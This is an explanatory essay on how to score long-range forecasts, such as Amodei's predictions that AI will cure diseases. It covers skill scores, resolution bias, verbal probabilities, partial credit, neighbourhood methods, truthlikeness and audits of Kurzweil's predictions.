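A forecaster may score 0.05 because of great skill or because the questions were easy. Every January, a critic could predict that no major disease will disappear that year, and an enthusiast could predict that AI models will do better on tests than the year before. Both would nearly always be right, but their records wouldn't help anyone decide whom to believe about the next ten years.

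A *skill score* deals with this by measuring the improvement over a simple baseline, such as always stating the base rate:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one who only matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. In an example from Brier's paper, ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his original scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a baseline forecast of 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The skill score is therefore about 0.55.

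Two invented forecasters each answer 100 questions. The first gets questions on which 95% of the events happen and says 95% every time, for a hit rate of 95%. The second gets questions that split evenly between yes and no, gives 70% to one side each time, and is right on 70 of them. The first has the better Brier score, 0.0475 against 0.21, but a skill score of zero. The second has a skill score of 0.16, despite the lower hit rate.

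The result depends on the baseline. In Brier's example, nobody could have known in advance that it would rain on exactly three occasions. If past weather records had suggested 20%, the baseline would have scored 0.44 and the forecasters' skill would have been slightly higher, at 0.57. For a prediction about cancer, the baseline might be the old decline of about 2% a year. A baseline of no progress would be a poor choice because it would make the forecaster look more skilful.

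Gneiting and Raftery explain that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is, so a forecaster may gain a little by misstating a probability. For the Brier score, this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Skill scores also only partly correct for differences in question difficulty, so the fairest comparison is between people who answered exactly the same questions.

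### How much one result can show

One result can help to choose between two forecasters, but it can't show that either is well calibrated. In the earlier example, B gave three times as much probability as A to the years 2028 to 2030. If the problem is solved in 2029, someone who had trusted them equally should then favour B by three to one.

Testing calibration takes many results, and even ten may not reveal a large error. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of ten unrelated events, and the true chance is 20%. About two times in three, two or fewer of the events will happen, which would not look strange to someone who expected one. Brier had 85 rain forecasts, enough to show a clear pattern. Rain fell on only about half of the occasions when forecasters had given it a chance of 80% or more.

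The results also need to be reasonably independent. Amodei's predictions about cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease all assume that AI will greatly speed up biology. If it doesn't, they will probably fail together, so they provide far fewer separate tests than they appear to. A bold forecaster can exploit such links. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who picks the winner of an evenly matched presidential election and bases every other political forecast on that guess. This person has a 50% chance of an excellent record, and is much more likely to top a ranking than a careful forecaster who spreads the probability between the candidates.

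Collecting enough results is even harder for long-range predictions. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* notes that few people have a public record of scored forecasts that look more than about a year ahead. Nobody can check a forecaster's calibration on ten-year medical predictions until a good number of them have come due.

### The bias from open questions

Scoring only the questions settled so far, to avoid waiting for the rest, makes events look more likely than they were, because a success can settle a question early but a failure usually can't be confirmed until the deadline.

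Suppose forecaster A gives the same probabilities for 100 problems, and they are exactly right. By the end of 2030, AI has solved 15 of the problems and the other 85 are still open. Someone who scores only the 2040 forecasts that are already settled will find that A gave each of those 15 problems a 50% chance and that all 15 were solved, so A will look far too pessimistic.

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) found the same effect in a simulation with a perfect forecaster, whose probabilities looked too low at every check before the last deadline had passed. Lehmann also cites the US Geological Survey, which in 2008 published the chances of large earthquakes in parts of California over the next 30 years. In 2019 an earthquake of magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in an area with less than a 10% chance of one above 6.7. People who look only at the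 earthquakes so far may conclude that the survey's probabilities were too low, but many of the forecasts for areas that stay quiet won't count as correct until 2038.

A few questions that settle before their deadlines can distort a large forecasting record. Lehmann examined 2,018 settled questions on Metaculus, only 35 of which had deadlines still in the future. Including those 35 raised the measured frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points relative to the forecasts. Metaculus corrects for this in its published record.

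The distortion can be much larger for questions about AI, which tend to have distant deadlines. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Charles Dillon looked at 41 questions that asked when something would happen in AI. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters expected, which might suggest that AI was moving faster than they thought. Including the open questions gave weak evidence of the opposite. Forecasters had given five of the events at least a 75% chance of happening by the time of his analysis, and only two had happened, although one of the other three perhaps should have counted.

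Lehmann recommends scoring a question only after its deadline has passed, even if the answer came earlier. A better solution is to collect a probability for each year from the start. Scorers could then score all of A's forecasts for 2030 that year, comparing the stated 15% with 15 successes and 85 failures, instead of waiting until 2040.

Sceptics sometimes wrongly count a prediction as a failure before its date has passed. The fact that cancer is still common in December 2026 is almost no evidence against a prediction for 2036. It would count against a forecaster who had also given a high probability for 2026.

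### What does "I think" mean as a probability?

All of these scores require a probability, so anyone scoring Amodei's "in, I think, less than a decade" has to decide how confident he was.

Psychologists have asked people for decades what such phrases mean to them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined several of these studies into average readings for 115 phrases, including these:

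| Phrase | Average reading | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| "Very likely" | 85% | 1,079 |
| "Believe" | 67% | 96 |
| "Likely" | 66% | 2,227 |
| "I think it's…" | 63% | 96 |
| "It's…, I think" | 52% | 96 |
| "Possible" | 46% | 2,663 |
| "Very unlikely" | 12% | 1,304 |

The figures for "I think" are the weakest. They appear to come from a single study in which people rated a speaker's confidence from 1 to 7, and Duan and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A confidence rating in the middle of such a scale doesn't necessarily mean a 50% chance.

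Amodei also put "I think" just before the date. He may have been sure that the diseases would eventually become relics and unsure only about how long it would take.

Averages also hide wide disagreement about what a word means. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use "possible" for anything from 17% to 89%. In Amodei's August 2026 post about curing most disease, "possible" may not express a probability, since something can be possible even if no one ever does it.

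In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports containing words such as "likely", for which the intelligence agencies have official numerical ranges. Participants gave the range they thought the writers meant, which overlapped with the official range by only 32% on average. The overlap rose to 66% when the official numbers appeared in brackets beside the word. Putting the numbers in a linked table or a pop-up made little difference.

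*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common or when its consequences are severe. Someone who thinks cures are rare may therefore read Amodei's words as a lower probability than he intended.

### Three ways to get a number

The first option, which doesn't need the speaker's cooperation, is to estimate a range from the speaker's words. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) offers a way to limit the influence of readers' own views. Its researchers asked 94 people how likely a named speaker thought an event was, separately from how likely they themselves thought it was. A scorer could show Amodei's sentence to a similar panel, and should do so before anyone knows the outcome.

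Suppose the panel's answers run from 50% to 90%. These are the possible Brier scores, next to those of a sceptic who said "very unlikely" and gets 12% from the table of phrases:

| Forecast | Score if the prediction comes true | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei at 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Amodei at 63% | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Amodei at 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Sceptic at 12% | 0.77 | 0.01 |

Amodei scores better than the sceptic if the prediction comes true and worse if it fails, wherever in the estimated range his real confidence lay. An estimated range is therefore good enough to compare people who clearly disagree. It can't be used to test calibration, because a bad result could be the fault of whoever estimated the range.

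Asking the speaker for a probability is better when it works. An interviewer could ask Amodei for the chance that the US cancer death rate will be 95% lower in 2036 than in 2026, then for the chance of a 50% fall, and then for the same figures for 2031. His own answers would show whether "I think" applied to the outcome or the date. The interviewer has to ask before the result is known, since people may remember their confidence differently afterward. Amodei could also decline to answer. Or he could give a number meant for investors, since a proper scoring rule encourages honesty only in people who care about their score, and the head of a company may care more about its share price.

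The third option is to offer a bet. Someone who risks $60 to win $40 should believe that the chance of winning is at least 60%, and offers at several odds can narrow the figure down. The money gives the speaker a reason to be honest if the stake is large enough to matter.

But a ten-year bet ties up money that could be earning interest. At 5% interest, $50 grows to about $81 in a decade. If the stakes earn nothing, an even bet that turns $50 into $100 makes sense only for someone more than 81% sure of winning. A person with 75% confidence would turn it down and might look insincere. Keeping the stakes in an account that earns interest for the winner solves this problem.

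The speaker's other wealth can also distort the answer. Amodei's fortune depends heavily on the success of AI, so money may be worth more to him in a future where his predictions fail. He may therefore refuse a bet on cures even at odds he considers fair. If he accepts, the odds set a rough minimum for his confidence, but we can infer little from a refusal.

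## How much credit should a partly fulfilled prediction get?

The Brier score and its relatives usually take an outcome of 1 or 0, but a broad prediction about science is likely to end somewhere in between. Suppose someone predicts that powerful AI, once it arrives, will cut deaths from cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's by 95% worldwide by 2036. This prediction could fall short in six ways:

- Some items on the list come true and others don't. Alzheimer's deaths fall by 95%, but the other two death rates barely move.
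- The effect is smaller than predicted. Deaths from all three fall by 60%.
- The result comes late. Deaths fall by 95%, but not until 2041.
- The scope is narrower. Deaths fall by 95% in rich countries only.
- AI is only partly responsible. Deaths fall by 95%, but half of the fall comes from vaccines that researchers developed without AI.
- The condition is never met. Powerful AI has not arrived by 2036.

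If the condition is never met, the prediction is not scored, even if deaths fall by 95% anyway. How much of the credit AI deserves is a separate question.

The other four shortfalls can occur together. For example, deaths might fall by 60%, five years late, and only in rich countries. A scorer who halves the credit for each of these three shortfalls would give the prediction one eighth of full credit, while a scorer who gives half marks on each and averages them would give it half. Both rules sound reasonable, but the second gives four times as much credit.

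### The arithmetic of lists

Lists are the most common case, and they can mislead even when every item has a clear probability. If ten independent claims each have a 30% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The expected number of claims that come true is three.

If the ten claims stand or fall together, the expected number is still three, but the chance of all ten and the chance of at least one are both 30%. Predictions about AI and medicine probably lie between these extremes. Suppose there is an even chance that AI greatly speeds up biology, and that each claim has a 55% chance if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Each claim still has a 30% chance overall:

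| | Independent | Partly linked | All stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten come true | 0.0006% | 0.13% | 30% |
| Chance that at least one comes true | 97% | 70% | 30% |
| Expected number | 3 | 3 | 3 |

It therefore matters whether a speaker's confidence applies to each item or to the whole list. In the video, Amodei said "I think" once about four kinds of illness. If that means he was 63% confident about each illness, and the four are independent, the chance that he is right about all four is 16%. If it means he was 63% confident about the whole list, he must have been about 89% confident about each illness.

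Predicting that some claims on a long list will come true asserts very little, though defenders of such lists often fall back on it. If the list has ten independent claims, an enthusiast who gives each a 30% chance expects at least one success with 97% confidence, but a sceptic who gives each only 10% still has 65% confidence. Neither has said which claims will succeed, or whether the important ones will. Adding more claims also makes the prediction safer. Twenty independent claims at 10% each have an 88% chance of producing at least one success.

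The number of successes says more than the fact that there were some:

| Claims that come true | Chance if each has 30% | Chance if each has 10% | Whom the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 34.9% | Sceptic, by 12 to 1 |
| One | 12.1% | 38.7% | Sceptic, by 3.2 to 1 |
| Two | 23.3% | 19.4% | Enthusiast, by 1.2 to 1 |
| Three | 26.7% | 5.7% | Enthusiast, by 4.6 to 1 |

One success out of ten is evidence for the sceptic's view, even though the enthusiast can cite a real cure. These odds assume the claims are independent.

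### Four ways to mark the same scorecard

Suppose two forecasters, Kim and Lopez, each predict how far the death rates from five diseases will fall in ten years. A scorer has given each disease a weight for its importance. All the numbers are invented:

| Disease | Weight | Actual fall | Kim's forecast | Lopez's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 40 | 30% | 45% | 35% |
| Heart disease | 35 | 40% | 55% | 35% |
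| Alzheimer's | 15 | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Tuberculosis | 7 | 50% | 55% | 90% |
| Sickle-cell disease | 3 | 60% | 65% | 95% |

A forecast counts as correct if it is within 10 percentage points of the actual fall. Under the graded scheme, a perfect forecast gets full credit, and the credit shrinks steadily to zero at an error of 50 points.

| Marking scheme | Kim | Lopez | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
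| All or nothing: every forecast must be correct | 0% | 0% | Neither |
| Item by item: share of forecasts that are correct | 60% | 40% | Kim |
| Weighted by importance | 25% | 75% | Lopez |
| Graded by distance from the target | 84% | 46% | Kim |

Kim was right about three diseases but missed by 15 points on each of the two that kill the most people. Lopez was right about those two but badly wrong about the rest.

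Even when the weights and the grading are combined, the winner depends on where credit runs out. Kim wins by 77% to 70% if it runs out at an error of 50 points, but Lopez wins by 56% to 41% if it runs out at 20. Someone who knew the results could therefore choose a cutoff that made either of them win, and defend the choice.

All-or-nothing marking makes sense when the parts of a prediction are useless on their own. A proof with a gap that nobody can fill doesn't establish the theorem, although a proof of a special case may be a result in its own right. For a list of diseases, all-or-nothing marking discards too much information, because it gives Kim the same zero as someone who was wrong about everything. It also favours people who predict less. Lopez would have scored 100% by forecasting only cancer and heart disease.

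Item-by-item marking has the opposite weakness, since a forecaster can pad a list with easy claims. A skill score removes most of the benefit.

Weighting items by importance keeps trivial ones from counting too much, but someone has to choose the weights. Mental illness, which disables far more people than it kills directly, would count for little on Amodei's list if items were weighted by number of deaths, and for a great deal if they were weighted by years of healthy life lost. Grading by how close the outcome came to the prediction suits medicine, where a 60% fall in cancer deaths would save many lives even if the prediction was 95%.

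### Can a Brier score use fractions?

The Brier score also works with partial credit. The scorer replaces the usual 0 or 1 with a fraction x and calculates (p − x)², where p is now the amount of credit the forecaster expects. If m is the average value of x that the forecaster expects, the expected score is:

E[(p − x)²] = (p − m)² + variance of x

As with yes-or-no outcomes, this is lowest when p = m, so honesty still gives the best expected score.

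For the cancer prediction, a scorer might publish this table of credits in 2026. The last column shows one forecaster's beliefs:

| Fall in the US cancer death rate by 2036 | Credit | Forecaster's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 25% | 0 | 50% |
| 25% to just under 50% | 0.25 | 30% |
| 50% to just under 75% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 75% to just under 95% | 0.75 | 6% |
| 95% or more | 1 | 2% |

The expected credit is 0.20, so this forecaster should state 0.20. Suppose an enthusiast states 0.90 and the rate then falls by 60%, which earns a credit of 0.5. The first forecaster has a squared error of 0.09, which is better than the enthusiast's 0.16.

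Suppose the scorer waits until 2036 and then decides that a 60% fall deserves 0.6. That sounds as reasonable as 0.5, but the two scores swap and the enthusiast wins. The table of credits therefore has to be public before the forecasts are made.

The proof also assumes that x does not depend on p. A judge who admires boldness might give more credit for the same 60% fall to a forecaster who promised a cure than to one who promised modest progress. Forecasters who expected such a judge would do better by exaggerating.

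Even with a fixed table, different beliefs can produce the same forecast. A forecast of 0.20 could mean a 20% chance of complete success and an 80% chance of nothing, or an 80% chance of a fall of between 25% and 50% and a 20% chance of less. Asking for a separate probability at each threshold distinguishes these beliefs, so fractional credit is mainly useful when a forecaster will give only one number.

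### Why late marking rewards vagueness

If nobody has set how much credit each outcome gets, a vague prediction has an advantage over a precise one. The statement that AI will eliminate most cancer can be read in several ways. The forecaster in the table above gives a 2% chance to a 95% fall in US cancer deaths, 20% to a fall of at least half, and 50% to a fall of at least a quarter. On the loosest reading, which uses five-year survival, the statement was already true when it was made.

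A speaker who commits to the 95% reading has a 2% chance of success. A speaker who leaves the meaning open, and whose supporters choose a reading in 2036, is certain to have some result to cite as a success. The public may have heard the 95% version, so the speaker gets the attention a bold claim attracts with no more risk of being wrong than a modest claim carries.

Hostile judges can exploit vagueness too. A critic who insists on the strictest reading has a 98% chance of being able to declare failure, and could do so even if cancer deaths fell by 90%. The verdict on a vague prediction therefore depends mostly on who judges it, and a speaker with many admirers will expect to gain from being vague.

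If the speaker won't choose one reading of the prediction, a scorer who asks a panel how confident the speaker sounded can also ask the panelists which reading they had in mind.

### Near misses in weather forecasting

Meteorologists ran into the problem of near misses when their computer models became detailed enough to predict individual storms. Suppose a forecast puts a storm over one town and it hits the next town instead. A scorer who checks each place separately will penalize the forecast twice, once for predicting rain in the first town and once for missing it in the second. A forecast of no rain anywhere would be penalized only once. Meteorologists call this the *double penalty*. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) notes that it also applies to timing errors.

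The timing version matters for predictions about cures. Suppose one person is certain that a cure will arrive in 2034, another is certain that it never will, and it arrives in 2036. A scorer gives each person a Brier score for every year, based on whether the cure arrived that year, and adds up the scores. The first person scores 2, for errors in 2034 and 2036, and the second scores 1, for the error in 2036. Lower Brier scores are better, so the person who said "never" beats the person who was two years out.

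*Neighbourhood methods* avoid this by comparing areas instead of points. In 2008 two scientists at the UK's Met Office, Roberts and Lean, in *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events*, introduced the most widely used of these, the *fractions skill score*. It works in three steps:

1. Mark each square of a map 1 if the rain exceeds a chosen amount and 0 if it doesn't. Do this once for the forecast and once for the radar record.
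2. Replace each mark with the fraction of squares marked 1 in the surrounding neighbourhood.
3. Compare the two sets of fractions.

In Roberts and Lean's illustration, the forecast is wrong about the central square, but 6 of the 25 squares around it are wet in both the forecast and the radar record. The forecast therefore counts as correct for that neighbourhood. With F for the forecast fractions and O for the observed ones, the score is:

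Fractions skill score = 1 − Σ(F − O)² ÷ (ΣF² + ΣO²)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and the worst score is 0. The method is still used, for example to judge AI rain forecasts in *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (2026).

In 2013 Duc, Saito and Seko extended the neighbourhood from space to time, which makes it possible to apply the method to a late cure. The map becomes a row of years, with a 1 in the year of the forecast and a 1 in the year of the event. A five-year window includes two years on either side. For a single event that misses its date by D years, the score works out as 1 − D/n for any window of n years longer than D, and as 0 for shorter ones:

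| Window | Cure two years late | Cure six years late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 0 |
| 3 years | 0.33 | 0 |
| 5 years | 0.60 | 0 |
| 7 years | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 13 years | 0.85 | 0.54 |

Roberts and Lean found the same pattern for a band of rain forecast in the wrong place. The forecast reached their standard for usefulness, a score of roughly 0.5, only when the neighbourhood was about twice as wide as the error. In real forecasts for ten days with summer storms, a model with a 1 km grid met that standard only over areas 40 to 70 km across. A detailed forecast can therefore be useful even if its details are unreliable, and the score shows how wide an area a user has to consider. On this measure, a forecaster whose date is off by six years needs a window of about 12 years, which is too wide to support a claim about what will happen "in less than a decade".

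One weakness of the score for marking scientific predictions is that a wide enough window gives credit to almost anything. If the cure comes in 2031, someone who picks a year at random from 2027 to 2036 will average 0.50 on a five-year window, so the 0.60 for a two-year miss is only 0.10 better than guessing. *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score* (2023) criticizes the usual standard for a useful forecast and proposes comparing forecasts with the score that random ones would get.

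The fractions skill score can also reward predicting too many events. Antonio (2026) showed in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* that doing so often improves a forecast's score, unless the forecast matches the observations very closely. If a forecast is unrelated to what happened and its fractions have a standard deviation about equal to their mean, predicting 73% too many events raises its score from 0.50 to 0.58 under Antonio's formula. This would be a serious flaw in scoring AI predictions, because the main criticism of the optimists is that they predict too many breakthroughs.

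Antonio's recommended remedy, which Roberts and Lean also used, is to compare the wettest 5% of squares in the forecast with the wettest 5% in the observations, whatever the amounts. This works when the question is where the heaviest rain fell. For cures, it would test whether a forecaster had named the diseases that improved most, but would ignore whether they had promised a 95% fall or a 10% one.

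Antonio also found that blurred forecasts, which spread light rain over a wide area, still tend to do better on this score than realistic ones that put heavy rain in slightly the wrong place. The effect is usually small when the forecast is reasonably good, but it means that neighbourhood methods reduce the advantage of vagueness without removing it.

They also define success differently. Ebert, in *A framework for neighbourhood verification of high resolution spatial forecasts*, describes one method that checks whether the average rainfall over an area was right, while the fractions skill score measures how often the rain exceeded a threshold. Someone scoring a prediction about diseases must similarly choose between measuring the average fall in deaths and counting the diseases that pass a set threshold.

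For dates, the ranked probability score is simpler. With one question for each year, a prediction that is two years off loses 2 points. If the questions run to 2046, the person who said "never" loses 11 points for a cure in 2036. No one has to choose a window, but the questions must run well past the predicted date. If they stopped in 2036, the person who said "never" would lose only 1 point and win again.

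### How close to the truth is a false prediction?

Philosophers have studied how close claims, even false ones, come to the truth, which they call *truthlikeness*. The solar system has eight planets, so the claims that it has nine and that it has nine billion are both false, but the first is much closer to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) traces the subject to Karl Popper, who believed that scientists progress by replacing one false theory with another. This counts as progress only if some false theories are better than others.

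In 1963 Popper proposed a definition of closeness to the truth based on all of a theory's logical consequences. One theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without more false ones, or fewer false ones without fewer true ones. This seems like a sensible way to score a list of predictions.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives a short proof. To illustrate it, suppose that by 2036 malaria has a cure but cancer and Alzheimer's do not.

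Ann predicted a cure for cancer, and Bob predicted cures for both cancer and malaria. Only malaria was cured. Bob seems closer to the truth because his prediction has an extra true consequence, that malaria would be cured. But it also has an extra false one, that both diseases would be cured. Any true consequence Bob adds can be combined with the false cancer prediction to make another false consequence, so he can't gain true consequences without also gaining false ones.

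Carla predicted cures for cancer and Alzheimer's. Ann seems closer to the truth because Carla made one more mistake. Carla's prediction also implies "if cancer has a cure, so does Alzheimer's". In standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, and cancer has no cure, so Carla's prediction has a true consequence that Ann's lacks. Ann's prediction can't have fewer false consequences than Carla's without also having fewer true ones.

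Counting only the true consequences doesn't help, because anyone whose prediction is already false could then move closer to the truth by adding any claim at all. The encyclopedia's example is the claim that there are nine planets and all of them are made of green cheese. A scoring rule with this flaw would reward the longest and wildest list of claims.

### Counting errors instead of consequences

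Tichý and others instead judge a claim by its similarity to the truth. They describe the world by a few basic features and count how many the claim gets wrong. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, then "cold, rainy and windy" contains one error and "cold, dry and still" contains three. For a complete list of cures, this is the same as item-by-item marking.

The approach can also score incomplete claims, by averaging the errors over every possibility they leave open. "Hot and rainy" leaves the wind open, so it averages 0.5 errors. "Hot, rainy and still" has one error. "It will be hot or it won't" rules nothing out, so it averages 1.5. A specific claim with one mistake can therefore score better than an empty claim that is certain to be true, as a scorer who wants to discourage vagueness should want. But philosophers disagree about whether averaging is the right method, and the Stanford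 Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus on truthlikeness in general.

Miller's deeper objection is that the number of errors depends on how someone describes the world. Suppose neither cancer nor Alzheimer's has a cure by the deadline. One forecaster predicted cures for both, and another predicted a cure for cancer only. A scorer who treats each disease as one item counts two errors for the first forecaster and one for the second.

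Another scorer describes the same facts with two different items: whether cancer has a cure and whether the two diseases end up alike. The forecaster who predicted two cures was wrong about cancer but right that the diseases would end up alike. The forecaster who predicted only a cancer cure was wrong on both items. This reverses the first scorer's ranking, although both scorers have the same information.

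The idea that diseases will be cured together is close to Amodei's argument that AI will speed up all of biology, so the second description is less contrived than it may seem. Ordinary lists raise the same difficulty. If someone splits cancer into lung, breast and bowel cancer, a forecaster who was wrong about cancer may now have three errors instead of one.

Miller found that the same thing can happen with measurements. Eyre (2023), in *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox*, sets out an example with two quantities, x and y, and two others calculated from them, p = y − 2x and q = 2y − 3x:

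| | x | y | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Prediction 1 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.700 |
| Prediction 2 | 0.150 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2.000 |

Prediction 1 is closer on both x and y, but Prediction 2 is closer on both p and q, even though anyone who knows either pair of values can work out the other.

Eyre answers that distance means little without a statement of uncertainty. If the measurements of x and y have equal and independent errors, the errors in p and q are larger and strongly correlated. Once a scorer allows for this, Prediction 2 fits about seven times worse than Prediction 1, whether the scorer uses x and y or p and q.

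This works when scientists know how accurate their instruments are. Someone who instead assumed equal and independent errors in p and q would favour Prediction 2. The method helps less with a list of cures, where people disagree about what matters rather than about measurement errors. In practice, a scorer can handle this by publishing the list of items in advance and having both forecasters accept it. Scoring doesn't require the measure philosophers want, which would work for every theory in every vocabulary.

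### Can an honest score reward near misses?

The ordinary Brier score ignores closeness. If a forecaster gives separate probabilities for each possible number of planets and there are eight, being certain of nine gets the same score as being certain of nine billion. Graham Oddie has argued that this is unavoidable, because no proper scoring rule can satisfy a basic requirement of closeness to the truth. If he were right, a scorer would have to choose between encouraging honest forecasts and giving credit for near misses.

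Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, replies that Oddie's requirement is too strict. In one of her examples, there are three planets. One person is certain that there are four, and another thinks two and four equally likely. Oddie's requirement does not allow the second person to score higher, because both people are off by one planet in every case they consider possible. Schoenfield thinks a scorer may reasonably prefer the second person for hedging. She proposes a weaker requirement, that the belief closer to the truth should score higher when everything else is equal, and shows that a version of the Brier score satisfies it in the cases she examines.

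The ranked probability score is proper and still gives credit for closeness. A scorer asks whether there are at least two planets, at least three, and so on, instead of asking for the exact number. The true number is eight, so someone who is certain of seven gets one question wrong, and someone who is certain of one gets seven wrong. In Schoenfield's example, the score is 1 for the person who is certain of four planets and 0.5 for the one who is undecided. This breaks Oddie's rule, but few people who score forecasts would object.

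The same method works for a fall in cancer deaths. Suppose the thresholds are 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%, and the actual fall is 60%. An enthusiast who was certain of a 95% fall and a sceptic who was certain of no fall each get two questions wrong and tie. Another question at 40% would put the enthusiast ahead, and one at 85% would put the sceptic ahead, so the scorer has to choose the thresholds before either of them makes a forecast.

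## What have audits of earlier predictions found?

Most people who score old predictions have no thresholds fixed in advance. They go back to a book or report years later, decide what each sentence meant, and judge whether it came true. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-studied case. He published more than a hundred dated predictions, and several people have scored them, with results ranging from 7% to 94%.

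### How Kurzweil marked himself

Kurzweil had already developed reading machines for blind people and speech recognition software when he published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. The book includes a long description of life in 2009. It is based on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that the power and price of information technology improve exponentially. Like Amodei 25 years later, he expected medical progress to accelerate. His reason was that medicine was becoming an information technology too.

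In October 2010, Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, went through 147 predictions from the book and gave these verdicts:

| Verdict | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 115 | 78% |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
| Partially correct | 17 | 12% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

He added the first two rows and claimed a score of 86%. A strict marker who accepted his verdicts would count only the first row, which gives 78%. Half credit for the partially correct predictions would raise his 86% to 92%. The choice of marking scheme therefore changes the score by up to 14 percentage points, much less than differences in the verdicts turned out to change it.

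Kurzweil mostly used "essentially correct" to mean that a prediction would come true within a year or two of its date. He defended this by citing his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor about whether a computer would pass the Turing test, in which it has to pass for a person in conversation, by 2029. If one passes in 2033, Kapor wins. But Kurzweil says his own vision would still have been better, because critics like Kapor think he is wrong by centuries. He has a point, since a score that rewards closeness would also rank a four-year miss above "never". However, he decided how much lateness to allow after he knew which predictions were late.

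Other verdicts are generous for reasons that have nothing to do with dates:

- He had predicted that many flying weapons would be the size of small birds or smaller. He marked this essentially correct, and his main example of a drone in use was a surveillance aircraft with a wingspan of 4.5 feet.
- He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, including rings and earrings. He marked this correct, citing music players worn on sleeves and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets.
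- He had predicted that bioengineered treatments would reduce the toll from cancer and heart disease. He marked this correct because death rates had fallen.

The third verdict shows how easily someone marking a prediction can overlook what caused the outcome. The US cancer death rate fell from 200.7 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 178.2 in 2007, or about 1.5% a year. But Kurzweil named better imaging as a major reason and wrote that the effects of new gene-based drugs would appear only in later statistics, so he hadn't shown that bioengineering was responsible for the decline. Someone who marks Amodei's prediction in 2036 could make the same mistake with AI.

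Kurzweil had given himself an even higher score earlier that year. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, reports in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* that in January 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the same book. He called 89 of them entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, for a score of 94%. By October he had found 39 more predictions in the book, and his score had dropped by eight points.

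He also complained that one of his critics had listed five false predictions and three accurate ones and ignored the rest. The complaint was fair, because nobody can estimate a success rate from examples that a critic or an admirer has picked.

### How other people marked him

*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) avoided this problem by covering all of the book's predictions for 2009. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, split them into 172 statements and recruited volunteers on two internet forums. Nine volunteers gave 531 ratings in total. Each worked through the statements in a different random order, choosing from true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false.

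Armstrong gave them written instructions:

- Allow until 2011, two years past the date in the book, and consider only the United States unless the statement names another place.
- Read words such as "many" and "routinely" as you would have understood them in 1999.
- Don't give an ambiguous statement the benefit of the doubt.
- Judge each statement separately from the ones around it.
- Don't mark a statement down for being obvious.

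The volunteers rated 42% of the statements they saw as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, gave 204 ratings under nearly the same instructions, but chose which statements to rate. Of their ratings, 30% were true or weakly true and 57% were false or weakly false.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the book's predictions for 2019. He asked 34 volunteers to judge whether each of 105 statements was true in 2019, without allowing extra years, and they gave 3,078 ratings. They rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. Kurzweil did worst on virtual reality. The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all about virtual reality and all rated false.

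The lowest score comes from Dan Luu, a software engineer who studied the records of well-known futurists in 2022. Luu took Kurzweil's predictions from a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited to support the 86% figure. The list covers several books and has target dates from 1985 to 2019. Luu found 59 predictions clear enough to mark and judged four correct (7%). Including a few doubtful cases would have raised the score to 7 out of 62 (11%).

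### Why the scores differ so much

| Audit | What was counted | Graders | Extra time allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | Himself | A few years | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | Himself | A year or two | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 531 ratings of 172 statements for 2009 | 9 | Two years | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 204 ratings of 171 statements for 2009 | A separate group | Two years | 30% |
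| Armstrong's 2020 volunteers | 3,078 ratings of 105 statements for 2019 | 34 | None | 24% |
| Luu | 59 predictions for 1985 to 2019 | 1 | None | 7% |

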